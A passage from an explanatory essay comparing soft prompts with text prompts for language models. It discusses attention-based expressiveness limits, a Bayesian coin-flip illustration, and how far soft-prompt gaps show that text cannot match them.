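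"Recovered" slightly overstates these results. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake could not cause others. At 99% accuracy, a passage of 1,568 tokens may contain 15 errors. If the model had to continue from its own output, an early error might lead it away from the passage.

The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary soft prompts hold this much information. Its vectors had to store arbitrary sequences, which a soft prompt for film reviews doesn't need to do. Text could do the same job if a person put the passage in the prompt and asked the model to repeat it. The only difference would be that the text prompt is much longer.

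### Limits that vectors and text share

The network determines what a prompt can change, however many possible prompts there are. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even though the embedding space is more expressive than the set of tokens. This is because soft prompts and prefixes cannot change the relative attention that a layer gives to different parts of the input.

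The argument follows from how attention works. At each position, an attention layer scores the other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the positions' value vectors. A prompt adds positions to this average but leaves the scores between positions of the input as they were. If the prompt takes a share α of the attention, every other weight shrinks by the same factor, and the layer's output changes from o to

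(1 − α) · o + α · v

where v is the average of the prompt's own value vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 20% to another. If the prompt takes half of all the attention, these fall to 30% and 10%. The ratio is still three to one.

A soft prompt can choose α and v much more finely than text can, because a vector can vary continuously while one token in a fixed position offers at most 128,256 options. Despite this advantage, the fixed ratio applies to soft prompts as well as text.

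The limit is less severe in a deep network than in a single layer. The prompt changes the first layer's output, so the second layer receives different vectors and computes different scores. Its attention can therefore shift between parts of the input, even though a prefix added at that layer can't cause this shift. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, soft prompts still recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 settings, although the researchers picked some of the saved prompts by their scores on the test benchmarks.

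The attention limit is a reason to expect soft prompts to fall short of fine-tuning. But it applies to text and soft prompts alike, so it can't by itself explain why text does worse than soft prompts.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* starts from a different theory, treating a network trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor assigns probabilities to possible tasks and updates them as it receives evidence. A text prompt is a piece of evidence, but a soft prompt need not match any evidence the network could receive.

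Coin flips show how these ideas relate to the length of a text. Take an ideal predictor that considers every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads next with a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt of three flips can produce only four predictions, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so it can't match a target of 70%. The gap here comes only from the prompt's length, because six heads in eight flips produce 70%. A longer prompt with the right proportion of heads would also keep the prediction near 70% as new flips arrive.

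Now suppose the target is a predictor for two possible coins, one with 20% heads and one with 70%. Its beliefs about the coin's bias have two peaks. A predictor that starts with every bias equally likely will have beliefs with a single peak after any sequence of flips, so no text, however long, gives the right behaviour. Soft prompting could not adapt the network optimally to a mixture of two coins either. The researchers conclude that only changes to the weights can overcome some limits of prompting.

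### When a gap is evidence

Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt is the best candidate for something that text can't express. They compared the probability the model assigned to each token with and without the prompt. The tokens whose probability most often rose were "?", "But" and "Check", and those whose probability most often fell were paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". They describe the change as a habit of questioning intermediate results, which the teacher also has.

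The habit can be described in words, but that doesn't show that words can produce it. Instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap between the student's and the teacher's predictions, compared with 86.8% for the soft prompt. A higher reasoning effort setting closed none of it. The random tokens that the soft prompt started from closed 2%, so even the best instructions did only about as well as a meaningless string. The model may mostly ignore such instructions, so these results don't show whether some other text could produce the habit.

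The comparison also leaves out the most promising kinds of text. Worked solutions by the teacher would demonstrate the habit rather than describe it, and a search could find text that directly reduces the gap. Until someone tries these, the result shows only that a few sensible instructions fail, and it may still be possible to put the habit into words.

In a further experiment, 80% of the improvement remained when only the response tokens could attend to the soft prompt, and 33% remained when only the question tokens could. So the soft prompt mostly guides the model while it writes the response, rather than changing how it reads the question. Text can work this way too, since a response can attend to the words of an instruction.

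If rounding a soft prompt to its nearest tokens lowers its score, the score depended on the vectors differing from those tokens' embeddings. Most of the rounding experiments show off-vocabulary information in this narrow sense. A text prompt may still be able to do the task, as the arithmetic prompts show. When a text that correctly states the task scores lower than the soft prompt, the soft prompt must do something that the statement doesn't, which could be as simple as setting the format of the answer.

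To conclude that text of a given length can't match a soft prompt, a researcher needs either a counting argument, as with the stored passages, or a complete search, as with one-token prompts. For longer prompts, a researcher can only make the conclusion more plausible, by showing that the gap remains after several unrelated searches and on new data where habits from the training set don't help. To conclude that no text of any length works, the researcher would also have to show that the gap remains as the texts get longer.

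Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the model tested, because another model might follow the same text better, as gpt-4o-mini did with Kongsomjit and colleagues' translations.
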